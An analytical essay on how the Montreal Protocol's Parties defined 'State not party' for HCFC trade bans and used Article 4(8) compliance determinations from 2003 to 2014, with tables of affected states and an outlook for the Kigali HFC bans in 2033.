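The Parties disagreed about the meaning of "not party" in the phrase "State not party to this Protocol", ten years after British officials writing about Taiwan had argued over the word "State". Bans on HCFC trade with non-parties were due to begin on 1 January 2004, and it was unclear whether they covered a state that had ratified only one of the two amendments on HCFCs. About half the Parties were in that position. Twenty states asked for a determination under Article 4(8) in case they needed one. The Parties instead agreed on a definition of "State not party to this Protocol" that excluded most of them, and returned to Article 4(8) in 2005 for four countries that were still late in ratifying.

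### One group of gases, two amendments

In the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, developed countries accepted a limit on their HCFC consumption. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2004), a proposal to change American trade rules, each country's limit is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption. This left some room for users to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. The American limit was 15,240 ODP tonnes from 1996.

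The consumption limit did not limit production, because the formula for consumption subtracts exports. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added a production limit for developed countries from 2004. It is the average of the original consumption limit and the figure produced by applying that limit's formula to production. In 2004 the American production limit was 15,537 ODP tonnes, while the consumption limit fell to 9,906 (65% of 15,240). A country in that position could make far more than it was allowed to use and export the difference. If it had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, it could make as much extra as it could export.

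Developing countries faced neither limit until 2016.

The Beijing Amendment also contained the bans on HCFC trade, so only states that had ratified it had to enforce them. Article 4(9) defined a non-party as any state that had "not agreed to be bound by the control measures in effect for that substance". This definition had been easy to apply until HCFCs, the first gases whose control measures came in two amendments.

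The *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations, shows how many states this affected. Of the Protocol's 184 Parties, 154 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment and 57 the Beijing Amendment. States must ratify the amendments in order, so 97 Parties had ratified Copenhagen but not Beijing, and 30 had ratified neither.

The United States raised the problem in July 2003 at a working group in Montreal. An American delegate chaired a smaller group, which came back with four readings of Article 4(9), listed in UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Third Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2003). The group could not choose between them, and its members wanted to consult their governments before deciding.

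### The four readings

Nine Parties sent written comments by early September, and UNEP circulated them before the November meeting. Malaysia asked only for an equitable approach, and Turkey reported on its ratification. The other seven took positions. The last two columns of the table show what each reading meant for a state that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment.

| What a state must ratify | Who supported it | If the state makes no HCFCs | If the state makes HCFCs |
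|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Brazil, Japan, South Korea | may trade | may trade |
| Copenhagen and Beijing | European Community | banned | banned |
| Copenhagen, and also Beijing if it makes HCFCs | United States; acceptable to Sri Lanka | may trade | banned |
| Copenhagen to import, and also Beijing if it makes HCFCs and wants to export them | Argentina; acceptable to Sri Lanka | may trade | may import but not export |

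On all four readings, a state that had ratified neither amendment was an outsider.

Brazil's case shows why the Parties needed a common answer. Brazil made no HCFCs. It had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in 1997, but its Congress was still considering the Beijing Amendment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written the American reading into its rules in January 2003, so an American company could have kept selling HCFCs to Brazil in 2004. Under the European Community's reading, a company in any European country that had ratified the Beijing Amendment would have had to stop. EPA later said the Parties had to act because of such conflicts between national rules.

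Brazil also warned that badly chosen trade measures could disrupt its move away from CFCs. If a ban had made HCFCs scarce in developing countries, some users would probably have kept their CFC equipment running, and the ozone layer would have been worse off.

### The European case for requiring both

The European Community, writing also for its 15 member states and the ten countries about to join, based its first argument on the Protocol's text. HCFCs were subject to two control measures, one on consumption and one on production, so a state that had accepted only one had not agreed to "the control measures in effect". Article 4 also does not distinguish between states that make HCFCs and states that do not.

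This is the most natural reading of the words. Japan argued instead that a state that had ratified either amendment had agreed to the control measures in effect. But Japan itself said that one amendment limits consumption and the other limits production and trade, and it gave no reason why accepting the first should count as accepting both.

The Community's other main argument was that all three rival readings would let companies get around the ban. It gave an example with three countries:

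- Country X makes HCFCs and has ratified both amendments.
- Country Y makes none and has ratified only Copenhagen.
- Country Z has ratified neither.

X may not sell HCFCs to Z. But if Y does not count as an outsider, X may sell them to Y. Y may then sell them to Z, because Y has not accepted the Beijing Amendment, which contains the ban on HCFC trade.

The example is sound, but how much gas could reach Z this way depends on Y. If Y is a developed country and Z is outside the Protocol altogether, every tonne Y resells counts against Y's Copenhagen limit under the Article 3 rule on exports. A developing country had no HCFC limit until 2016, so it could have resold as much as it could buy. The Community's reading would have barred X from supplying such a country, but a producer that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment could still have sold to both Y and Z.

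The obvious objection was that this reading would immediately turn 127 Parties into non-parties. The Community answered that the Meeting of the Parties could use Article 4(8) to exempt those that complied. This also dealt with resale, because Y would have to refuse to sell HCFCs to Z before it could qualify to buy them from X.

This was legally the most coherent of the proposals, but it was hard to carry out. The Parties were to meet in Nairobi on 10 November, seven weeks before the ban began, which left too little time to examine each of more than a hundred countries. The Community therefore pointed to Decision IV/17C, the provisional scheme of 1992, as a possible precedent. A similar decision would also have let the Parties leave the meaning of Article 4(9) open.

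The Community itself stood to benefit from a generous exemption. It did not become a Party to the Beijing Amendment until March 2004, and Austria, Belgium, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Portugal joined even later. Under the Community's own reading, it and these six states would all have been non-Parties for HCFCs on 1 January 2004.

### The arguments for a looser test

South Korea argued that the Copenhagen Amendment already covered production, because production is part of the formula for consumption. But a consumption limit only restricts what a country makes for its own use. Suppose a country has a consumption limit of 1,000 ODP tonnes, makes 5,000 and exports 4,200 to developing-country Parties. Its consumption is 800, so it meets the Copenhagen limit. The buyers had no limit on HCFCs until 2016, so no country's limit would have covered the 4,200 tonnes. The Beijing Amendment's production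 limit was meant to cover this case.

The United States avoided that problem by proposing that producers would have to ratify both amendments, while other states would be judged by what they were actually doing. A country with no HCFC factory is already within any production limit, so ratifying the Beijing Amendment would not change its output. Refusing to trade with it would punish it for not promising to stay within limits it already met.

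The American reading is fair to the country, but the test in Article 4(9) is what a state has agreed to, and a state with no factory today could build one next year without breaking any promise. Sri Lanka found the American reading acceptable but saw this problem, and wanted a system to watch for new HCFC plants in countries that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment. The American reading also did nothing about resale, since Country Y in the European example makes no HCFCs.

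Article 4(8) already allowed the Meeting to judge non-parties by their conduct, whereas the American rule let each country judge for itself whether a supplier or customer was a producer. The United States recognised the problem and included among its open questions whether the Meeting, rather than each country, should take account of non-production.

Argentina argued that it would be disproportionate to treat a state that had accepted the consumption limits the same as one that had accepted nothing, and that doing so would give states no additional reason to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment. The second claim seems wrong, because a state must ratify the Copenhagen Amendment before it can ratify the Beijing Amendment. A ban that a state can lift only by ratifying Beijing therefore gives it a reason to ratify both.

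Argentina's argument about timing was much better. Article 4(9) refers to control measures "in effect", and no limit on HCFCs would be in effect for developing countries until 2016, so Argentina concluded that the bans could not apply to them before then. The wording does not quite support this, since the phrase is "in effect for that substance", not "for that state", and the limits for developed countries were in effect. But applying the bans earlier was hard to defend. They would have cut off HCFC trade with a developing country for not ratifying the two amendments, even though ratifying them would not have required it to limit HCFCs for another twelve years.

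Sri Lanka raised the situation of small developing countries. Many of them made no HCFCs and neither made nor used the other gases in the Beijing Amendment, so they had little reason to ratify it quickly. Sri Lanka thought requiring both ratifications would do such countries "a great injustice". It also expected illegal trade to grow, because most developing countries had no national rules on trade with non-parties. While the Community feared that goods would reach non-parties lawfully through a third country, Sri Lanka feared that governments would take on a ban they could not enforce and that existing trade would continue in breach of it.

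### Twenty requests for a determination

On 26 August 2003, before the Parties had settled the argument, the Secretariat wrote to all of them about Article 4(8) and asked any that wanted to use the clause to send evidence of compliance by 28 September. UNEP's *Parties that have filed a request to make use of Article 4* (2003) lists the 20 that had applied by 27 October. Five were developed countries or former Soviet republics with developed-country deadlines: Australia, Belarus, Greece, Kazakhstan and Russia. The other 15 were developing countries, including Colombia, which had received the first determination in 1992.

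Many of them might not have passed. The Secretariat checked their 2002 data against all the control measures in Articles 2A to 2I and found possible breaches in seven cases:

| Country | Gas in possible breach |
|---|---|
| Cameroon | halons, methyl bromide |
| Mexico | halons |
| Morocco | HBFCs |
| Nicaragua, Papua New Guinea, Russia, Thailand | methyl bromide |

None of these concerned HCFCs, the gases the countries wanted to keep trading. The Secretariat noted that the methyl bromide limits did not yet bind Papua New Guinea or Russia, neither of which had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. Not being bound would not have helped them under Article 4(8), because an outsider qualifies under that clause only if it meets limits it has not accepted.

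Like Victor, the United States described the test more narrowly in its comments, considering only the control measures and trade provisions "for that substance". The difference could have decided the outcome for about a third of the applicants.

The United States also listed as an open question whether, under Article 4(8), developing countries could rely on their later deadlines. If they could not, the 15 developing countries on the list would have had to meet HCFC limits that did not apply even to developing countries that had ratified every amendment.

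### Decision XV/3

Delegates from 33 countries met in Nairobi on 8 November, two days before the Meeting of the Parties opened, and reached agreement. The Meeting adopted the result by consensus as UNEP's *Decision XV/3*. It contains three rules for Parties to the Beijing Amendment:

1. A developing country does not count as an outsider for HCFCs until 1 January 2016, whatever it has ratified. (The Parties later brought this date forward to 2013.)
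2. Any other state is an outsider unless it has accepted both amendments.
3. A state caught by the second rule nevertheless escapes the ban until the end of the Seventeenth Meeting, in December 2005, if it takes certain steps by 31 March 2004. It must notify the Secretariat that it intends to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible, certify that it is in full compliance with Articles 2, 2A to 2G and 4 as amended at Copenhagen, and send supporting data. It must update the data by 31 March 2005.

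The decision thus adopted the Community's reading for developed countries and Argentina's argument about timing for developing ones. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *MOP 15 Highlights* (2003) reports that Nigeria reaffirmed in the plenary that the Beijing Amendment did not apply to developing countries. That went further than the decision, which only postponed the bans. The decision left out the American distinction between producers and non-producers, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to rewrite its rules. It planned for the new rules to take effect on 16 August 2004, more than seven months after the ban began.

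The third rule looks like a group exemption under Article 4(8), and the Parties cited that paragraph in the preamble. But they did not determine that anybody complied. They agreed that a state that filed the right papers would "fall outside the definition" of an outsider, so there was no ban for a determination to lift. The differences matter in practice:

| | Determination under Article 4(8) | Late ratifiers under Decision XV/3 |
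|---|---|---|
| Status of the state | an outsider that Parties may trade with | not an outsider for HCFCs |
| How it qualifies | the Meeting finds that it complies | it certifies that it complies |
| Limits it must meet | Articles 2 and 2A to 2I | Articles 2 and 2A to 2G |
| Trade bans it must apply | all those in force, including the ban on HCFCs | those in force after Copenhagen, which do not include HCFCs |
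| Must it intend to ratify? | no | yes |

The Parties stopped at Article 2G, which left out the limits on methyl bromide and bromochloromethane. This helped Russia, whose only possible breach in the Secretariat's table concerned methyl bromide. Russia would probably have failed the full test in Article 4(8) on the 2002 figures, but it could truthfully certify compliance with the shorter list.

The row on trade bans shows a worse result. At Copenhagen the Parties had not yet banned trade in HCFCs with anyone, so a late ratifier could comply with Article 4 "as amended by the Copenhagen Amendment" and still sell HCFCs to outsiders. Australia, for example, could have bought HCFCs from Japan and sold them to Belarus, which is the resale the Community had warned about. Developing countries could do the same until 2016 without a certificate. The Parties responded only in the preamble, where they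 said they expected those that had ratified the Beijing Amendment to trade in ways that would not lead to HCFCs reaching outsiders. That puts the burden on the original seller, who may have little idea where a customer's stock will end up.

The Parties called their decision "a single interpretation" of the treaty's term, which is a fair description of the first two rules. The general law of treaties gives weight to parties' later agreement on what a treaty means, which may be why the decision opens by affirming that the Meeting was acting by consensus. The third rule is harder to see as interpretation, because whether a state has "agreed to be bound" by a limit cannot depend on whether its letter reached the Secretariat by 31 March. In effect, the Parties waived the ban for a group of their own members for two years, and calling the waiver a definition meant they did not have to judge each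 member's data before January.

Another problem was that the ban began on 1 January, but states had until the end of March to file. The decision does not make clear whether a state counted as a non-party until it filed. The 1992 scheme was unclear in a similar way.

### Who filed in time

The Secretariat passed the papers to the Implementation Committee, which discussed them in Geneva in July 2004. UNEP's *Comments by the Implementation Committee on information received by the Secretariat* (2004) shows that 17 countries with developed-country deadlines had not ratified the Beijing Amendment. Five of them (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan) had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment either.

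| Filed by 31 March 2004 | Did not file |
|---|---|
| Australia, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Ukraine | Austria, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Belgium, Ireland, Latvia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |

The Committee concluded that the eight states in the first column would "appear to fall outside the definition" of an outsider, provided they updated their data in 2005. In its comments, the Committee cited no figures and recorded only whether each state had sent the required information. This is consistent with the decision, which made the exemption depend on filing, but the comments are therefore not evidence that the eight complied.

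Five of the nine that did not file were former Soviet republics outside the European Union. Belarus had asked for a determination under Article 4(8) the previous October but did not send what Decision XV/3 required. The available records do not explain why, but Belarus may have been unable to declare an intention to ratify the Beijing Amendment. It had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, and the Secretariat had received no information that it was preparing to ratify either amendment.

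The other four were European Union members by the time the Committee met, and it was unsure how to treat them. The European Community had become a Party to the Beijing Amendment on 25 March 2004, six days before the deadline. If it could ratify on behalf of its members, Austria, Belgium and Ireland were already covered and did not need to file, nor did Greece, Italy and Portugal, which had filed anyway. If it could not, Austria, Belgium and Ireland would count as non-parties because they had not filed. Latvia was a separate problem because it joined the Union only in May, after the deadline. The Committee set out these possibilities and left the choice to the Parties.

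It also suggested that any state that had missed the deadline could ask the Sixteenth Meeting, in November 2004, for a determination under Article 4(8). The clause had become the fallback for states that had failed to use an easier route. The Parties made no determination at that meeting.

### The determinations of 2005

The exemption for late ratifiers was to expire on the last day of the Seventeenth Meeting, in December 2005. Some ratified just in time. *COP-7/MOP-17 Highlights* (Alvarenga, Barnsley and colleagues, 2005) reports that two days before the meeting ended, the European Community told delegates that Greece had recently ratified. For those that did not, the Parties now used Article 4(8) itself.

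UNEP's *Decision XVII/3* found that Belgium, Poland and Portugal were in full compliance with Articles 2, 2A to 2I and 4, "including its Beijing Amendment". The finding was based on the countries' Article 7 data and a review by the Implementation Committee. UNEP's *Decision XVII/4* made the same finding for Tajikistan in nearly identical words. All four exemptions began on 17 December 2005, the day after the meeting, so there was no break in trade for a country that Decision XV/3 had covered. They ran until the end of the Eighteenth Meeting in late 2006.

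These were the first determinations for named countries since those for Poland and Turkey in 1994, and the third for Poland. They were stricter than the arrangement they replaced. The four countries had to meet the limits on methyl bromide and bromochloromethane and the production limit on HCFCs. They also had to apply the HCFC trade ban themselves, which closed the resale route while the exemption lasted.

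The decisions are hard to reconcile with the Committee's comments of the year before. The Parties described all four countries as having notified the Secretariat "pursuant to decision XV/3", but the Committee had listed Belgium and Tajikistan among those that missed the deadline. On a strict view, Tajikistan had been an outsider since 2004, and the expiry of Decision XV/3 did not change its status. The Parties seem to have accepted late papers, or to have cared more that the country was now trying to ratify. They also treated Belgium, Poland and Portugal as outsiders, although the European Community had been a Party to the Beijing Amendment since March 2004. This implies that the Community's ratification did not count for its member states, though the Parties may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

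As in the 1990s, each country had promised to ratify. The Parties acknowledged that ratification was under way in all four and expressed regret that the countries could not finish in time. Unlike in 1993 and 1994, the Parties did not ask for a special data report in exchange for the exemption, although each country still owed its ordinary annual report. They also set an end date for both the finding of compliance and the permission to trade, so a country that had not ratified by the end of the Eighteenth Meeting would have needed a new finding.

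## The seven states exempted in 2012, and the clause since then

After the determinations of December 2005, the Parties did not use Article 4(8) again until November 2012, when they applied it to seven developing countries that had not finished joining the Beijing Amendment and were about to lose their HCFC imports. All seven ratified before the exemption ran out. By the end of 2014 every Party had ratified, so no state needed the clause. That may change in 2033, when bans on HFC trade begin.

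### Why the ban came early

Decision XV/3 had spared developing countries from the HCFC trade ban until 2016, the year their own HCFC limits were to begin. In 2007 the Parties brought those limits forward with Decision XIX/6, which required developing countries to freeze HCFC production and consumption in 2013 at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. They then had to cut both by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and to stop by 2030 apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The Parties made the change by adjustment, so no country had to ratify it.

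A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XX/9*, the Parties amended the earlier decision to move the start of the trade ban from 2016 to 2013 to match. This kept to Argentina's principle that a country should not face the ban before it faces the limits. But governments that still had to get one or more amendments through their parliaments now had three fewer years to do so.

In January 2011 Nepal, which had not yet ratified even the Copenhagen Amendment, asked the Secretariat for help with its position under Article 4(8). UNEP's list of the Implementation Committee's recommendations shows that the Committee first asked Nepal for more information on its commitment to the Copenhagen limits, and asked the Secretariat for Nepal's HCFC consumption since 2001. Later that year the Committee thanked Nepal for data that confirmed its compliance, but told it that the ban would not apply to developing countries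 until 2013. The Committee did not propose a determination for Nepal to use when the ban took effect. Nepal no longer needed one after it ratified the Beijing Amendment in May 2012.

According to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/1*, 14 of the 197 Parties had still not joined the Beijing Amendment on 16 November 2012, about six weeks before the ban was to begin.

### Seven exemptions without a special review

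In UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2*, the Parties found that Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua were in full compliance with Articles 2, 2A to 2I and 4 of the Protocol, "including its Beijing Amendment". The exemption ran from 1 January 2013 until the next annual meeting ended on 25 October. As in earlier cases, each country had told the Secretariat that it was in the process of ratifying.

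The Parties admitted in the preamble that the Implementation Committee had not specifically considered six of the seven states under Article 4(8). They left Nicaragua, the seventh, out of that sentence without explaining why. For the six, they relied on the Committee's general report to the Meeting, which indicated that these states were complying and had submitted their data. This satisfies the clause, which requires a decision by the Meeting but not a review by a committee. A special review might have made little practical difference, since it would have used the same Article 7 data.

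More seriously, the data could show little about HCFCs, the gases the seven countries wanted to keep buying. Those countries' HCFC limits began on 1 January 2013, the same day as the exemption, so the Parties certified all seven before any of them had a limit to meet. Figures for 2013 were not due until September 2014, eleven months after the exemption ended.

The decision also suggests that a developing country can rely on its later deadlines, a point the text of Article 4(8) leaves open. The best evidence is Ecuador. In UNEP's list of recommendations, the Committee congratulated Ecuador on keeping its 2010 consumption of one gas to 40.8 ODP tonnes, within an agreed target of 52.8. The list calls the gas methyl chloroform in one entry and methyl bromide in another, but by 2010 developed countries had already been required to phase out both, apart from a few exempted uses. Unless Ecuador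 had stopped consuming the gas completely by 2012, it could have been in "full compliance" only on the developing-country timetable.

The Parties had apparently tested Colombia against the ordinary schedule in 1992. This may be because Colombia was then a full non-party, while all seven countries in 2012 were Parties to the Protocol and Article 5 grants the delay to "any Party". A developing country outside the Protocol would still have had reason to worry about being held to the ordinary schedule.

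### Certificates and annual requests

The Parties also offered a second route to developing countries that they had not named. By 31 March 2013, such a country had to:

1. notify the Secretariat that it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible;
2. certify that it was in full compliance with Articles 2, 2A to 2I and 4 "as amended by the Copenhagen Amendment";
3. submit supporting data, which the Secretariat would post on its website within a week.

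The country would then "fall outside the definition" of a non-party until the end of the 2013 meeting. The arrangement closely followed the 2003 scheme for developed countries, with two improvements. The certificate now covered methyl bromide and bromochloromethane, and publication let exporters see which countries they could supply.

However, the Parties kept the main fault of the 2003 scheme, which let a country certify compliance and still resell HCFCs to outsiders. But the seven named countries had to meet the Beijing version of Article 4, which forbids such sales. The drafting was also careless, since the Beijing Amendment added Article 2I, so there is no Copenhagen version of it.

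For exemptions after the 2013 meeting, the Parties set up a standing procedure. A state would send a request to the Secretariat before the Implementation Committee's last session ahead of the annual meeting. The Secretariat would pass it to the Committee, which would review the state's Article 7 data and draft a recommendation. The Parties would consider such requests every year.

Governments had used the clause for twenty years without a procedure like this. They now knew where to apply and by when, and that the Committee would review their data. The Parties did not require an applicant to promise to ratify, so a state could in principle have stayed outside the Beijing Amendment and asked for an exemption every year. But the Parties did not give applicants a right to be heard or to receive reasons for a refusal, the two protections whose absence counted against the United States in the WTO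 shrimp case. The procedure also applies only to states outside the Beijing Amendment, so full non-parties and states outside the Kigali Amendment would have to rely on it as a precedent.

### What happened in 2013

There is no sign that anybody used the new procedure in its first year. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013) describes six draft decisions from the Committee, on Azerbaijan, France, Kazakhstan, HCFC baselines, missing data and licensing systems. None concerned Article 4(8). The Committee could have turned down a request without drafting a decision, as it had with Nepal, but its president mentioned no such request, and no certificates, when he reported to the Meeting.

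The seven had no reason to apply again because all had ratified. The table shows when each of the 15 remaining states joined the Beijing Amendment, based on dates in ECOLEX, an environmental-law database. An amendment takes effect for a state about ninety days after it ratifies.

| State | Position from 1 January 2013 | Ratified | In force for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua | exempt by name | 7 November 2012 | 5 February 2013 |
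| Chad | exempt by name | 2 January 2013 | 2 April 2013 |
| Ecuador | exempt by name | 31 January 2013 | about 1 May 2013 |
| Bolivia | exempt by name | 4 September 2013 | 3 December 2013 |
| Bahrain | exempt by name | 25 September 2013 | 24 December 2013 |
| Haiti | exempt by name | 8 October 2013 | 7 January 2014 |
| Kenya | exempt by name | 9 October 2013 | 7 January 2014 |
| Djibouti | could certify | 6 February 2013 | 7 May 2013 |
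| Iran | could certify | 14 February 2013 | 15 May 2013 |
| Botswana | could certify | 21 February 2013 | 22 May 2013 |
| Papua New Guinea | could certify | 12 November 2013 | 10 February 2014 |
| Saudi Arabia | could certify | 14 March 2014 | 12 June 2014 |
| Libya | could certify | 15 April 2014 | 14 July 2014 |
| Kazakhstan | under the ban | 19 September 2014 | 18 December 2014 |
| Mauritania | could certify | 4 December 2014 | 4 March 2015 |

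(The database gives Iran's two dates in the wrong order and the same date twice for Ecuador. The table corrects both, using the ninety-day rule.)

Nicaragua is not among the 14 states the Parties listed in November 2012 because it had ratified nine days before their count. The Parties exempted it anyway, presumably because the amendment would not take effect for it until five weeks after the ban began. This implies that a state counts as a non-party until the amendment is in force for it. On that reading, Bolivia, Bahrain, Haiti and Kenya became non-parties again for between 39 and 74 days after their exemption expired on 25 October 2013.

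The wording of Article 4(9) supports a more lenient reading. It defines a non-party as a state that "has not agreed to be bound", and a state agrees to be bound when it ratifies. On that reading, there was no gap in 2013 and Nicaragua had never needed an exemption. American rules also count a state as a Party once it has deposited its ratification, according to EPA. The Parties probably included Nicaragua to be safe and did not think about the consequences for the others.

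Some governments seem to have ratified the Beijing Amendment sooner because of the threat of a ban. Of the 35 states that had not ratified it at the start of 2010, 11 did so in the next two years, and 20 of the remaining 24 did so in 2012 and 2013. This is only suggestive, because 14 states had ratified in 2009, when the ban was still more than three years away. But the Secretariat did use the threat at the 2013 meeting, where its head urged the last five states to ratify quickly "in order to avoid trade sanctions".

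### Kazakhstan under the ban

Kazakhstan was the only one of the last five with developed-country deadlines, and it had been under the HCFC ban far longer than the others. It had asked for a determination in 2003 and filed a certificate in 2004, but its protection ended in December 2005. In 2010, the Parties noted in UNEP's *Decision XXII/17* that Kazakhstan could not trade in HCFCs with them because it had failed to ratify.

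At least one prohibited sale took place. The Committee found in 2011 that the European Union had broken the Protocol by exporting 16.6 tonnes of HCFCs to Kazakhstan in 2009. It accepted the Union's explanation and noted that the Union had tightened its procedures. The quantity was small, about 0.9 ODP tonnes if the gas was HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055.

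UNEP's *Decision XXVI/13* gives Kazakhstan's HCFC consumption as 90.75 ODP tonnes in 2011, 21.36 in 2012 and 83.32 in 2013, against a limit of 9.9 in each year. If the 2013 consumption was all HCFC-22, it was about 1,500 tonnes of gas. The Parties did not record where the HCFCs came from. The ban had bound China since August 2010, and Russia and India for longer. Unless Kazakhstan made the gas itself or bought it from another non-party, some of its suppliers must have broken the ban.

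In UNEP's *Decision XXV/12* of October 2013, the Parties asked Kazakhstan for an explanation and a plan. They said they would treat it like "a party in good standing" as long as it was working towards the limits, but warned that they might have exporters stop supplying it with HCFCs if it failed. This response was odd because Kazakhstan still had not joined the Beijing Amendment, and the Parties to that amendment were already required to refuse it HCFCs. At least in this decision, the Parties treated Kazakhstan as a member in difficulty and ignored its status as a non-party for HCFCs.

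Kazakhstan told the same meeting that it would ratify by the end of the year. It did so in September 2014, when its latest reported consumption was more than eight times the limit. Consumption that high would have disqualified it under Article 4(8), but ratification ended the ban anyway. The Parties then accepted a plan that gave it until 2015 to return to 9.9 ODP tonnes.

Tajikistan had also fallen under the ban, though less visibly. Its 2005 exemption expired in late 2006 and the Parties did not renew it, but Tajikistan did not ratify the Beijing Amendment until May 2009. Belgium, Poland and Portugal, the other three countries exempted in 2005, had all ratified within five months.

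Mauritania was the last state to ratify the Beijing Amendment. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014) reports that the country's ratification papers arrived on 4 December 2014, fifteen years after the Parties adopted the amendment.

### The clause in national law

A determination only permits trade, so whether a Party's companies can trade still depends on that Party's own law. Under a rule EPA issued in March 2014, a determination would have taken effect in the United States without a further decision by any American official. The rule bans trade with a state outside the relevant amendment unless the state is "complying with" that amendment, which EPA defined as having been "determined to be complying" by a Meeting of the Parties. A certificate of the kind the Parties accepted in 2004 and 2013 would not be enough, because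 the Meeting makes no finding about the state that files it.

EPA had kept its own list of countries that complied without joining. It listed Colombia in 1993, but the list was empty by 2014. EPA deleted it and told companies to consult the Secretariat's website, because keeping such lists current took too much work. The agency also named four states still outside the Beijing Amendment and noted that none had a determination, though it wrongly described Kazakhstan as a developing country under Article 5. Fewer than six American companies had exported HCFCs to the affected countries in recent years.

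The New Zealand Government's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) extended the definition of a "complying country" from Article 2I to Article 2J, which covers HFCs, fourteen years before the treaty's own test is due to include Article 2J. For HFCs, the regulations define a "party" as a party to the Kigali Amendment. A country that obtained a determination in the meantime under the existing test might not meet New Zealand's definition, though no such country exists.

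### Who could need a determination in 2033

More than 160 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by the end of 2025, including China, India, the United States and the European Union. That is well above the seventy needed for the HFC trade bans to begin on time. Fewer than forty parties had not ratified, and from 2033 any that still have not will be unable to buy HFCs from the main producers without a determination under Article 4(8).

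If the Kigali Amendment takes as long to ratify as the Beijing Amendment did, there will be no non-parties left when its trade bans begin. The Parties adopted it in October 2016, and fifteen years from then is October 2031, more than a year before the bans. HFCs have been more contentious, though. IISD's *Summary report, 21–25 October 2013* (2013) says India asked the 2013 meeting to take HFCs off its agenda, with support from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Cuba and Libya. India has since ratified, but one or two governments with similar objections could still hold out.

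The Parties can at least expect to avoid a repeat of the 2003 dispute. A single amendment contains the HFC limits on both consumption and production, along with the trade bans, so a state cannot accept one limit without the other. The bans also start after every country's limits do. The last group of developing countries (India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and six Gulf states) must freeze its HFC use in 2028.

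A state that stays outside the Kigali Amendment would have more trouble proving that it complies. Its limit is a percentage of a baseline, and the HFC part of that baseline is average consumption in 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries, or in 2024 to 2026 for India's group. A government outside the amendment has no duty to report HFC figures for those years and may not have collected them.

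Even some governments that do report have struggled to document their baselines. In 2025 the Committee refused to approve changes to Armenia's HFC figures for 2020 to 2022 and to Somalia's for 2022 because neither had sent enough evidence. It approved similar requests from Guinea, Morocco and others. An applicant in 2033 would have to reconstruct figures up to thirteen years old, whereas Hong Kong in 1993 had to go back only seven years.

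The choice of timetable would matter more than it did in 2012, because the 2033 limit is 90% of baseline for developing countries and 30% for most developed ones. If the Parties treated a developing country that had not ratified as they treated Ecuador, it would probably have to meet only the 90% limit.

Full non-parties are likely to be rare, because an existing member could become one only by withdrawing. A new state could be a full non-party for a time. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, joined the Protocol in January 2012 and ratified all four amendments that October, less than three months before the HCFC ban would have applied to it. Taiwan will continue to have HFC rules modelled on the treaty, but the clause will still be open only to states.

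## What the cases share, and why so few states used the clause

Between 1992 and 2012 the Parties exempted fifteen states by name, including Turkey twice and Poland three times. Only Colombia was a full non-party. The others were late ratifiers. They were Parties to the Protocol, but the London or Beijing Amendment was not yet in force for them.

| State | Year | Status | Evidence | Exemption ran | Ratified |
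|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 1992 | full non-party | data sent to the Secretariat and the Meeting | January 1993 to March 1994 | 6 December 1993 |
| Jordan | 1993 | late ratifier, London | 1992 data, accepted by the Committee | to October 1994 | 12 November 1993 |
| Malta | 1993 | late ratifier, London | 1992 data, which the Committee had found incomplete | to October 1994 | 4 February 1994 |
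| Poland | 1993 | late ratifier, London | 1992 data, accepted by the Committee | to October 1994 | 2 October 1996 |
| Turkey | 1993 | late ratifier, London | 1992 data, accepted by the Committee | to October 1994 | 13 April 1995 |
| Poland | 1994 | late ratifier, London | 1993 data | no clear end date | 2 October 1996 |
| Turkey | 1994 | late ratifier, London | 1993 data | no clear end date | 13 April 1995 |
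| Belgium | 2005 | late ratifier, Beijing | Article 7 data and Committee review | December 2005 to late 2006 | 6 April 2006 |
| Poland | 2005 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | by May 2006 |
| Portugal | 2005 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | by May 2006 |
| Tajikistan | 2005 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | May 2009 |
| Bahrain | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | Article 7 data and the Committee's general report | January to October 2013 | 25 September 2013 |
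| Bolivia | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | 4 September 2013 |
| Chad | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | 2 January 2013 |
| Ecuador | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | 31 January 2013 |
| Haiti | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | 8 October 2013 |
| Kenya | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | the same | the same | 9 October 2013 |
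| Nicaragua | 2012 | late ratifier, Beijing | Article 7 data | the same | 7 November 2012 |

The London dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database, and Belgium's date from *Status of Ratification*, a table based on United Nations records.

The Parties also made three exemptions that let any state trade if it met certain conditions, without naming the states. UNEP lists these three decisions under the same heading as the six that exempt a state by name, making nine in all.

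| Year | Who could use it | Known use | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | any outsider | 22 applied, and the Committee accepted data from 13 | November 1993 |
| 2003 | states with developed-country deadlines outside the Beijing Amendment | 8 filed in time | December 2005 |
| 2012 | developing countries outside the Beijing Amendment that the Parties had not named | none | October 2013 |

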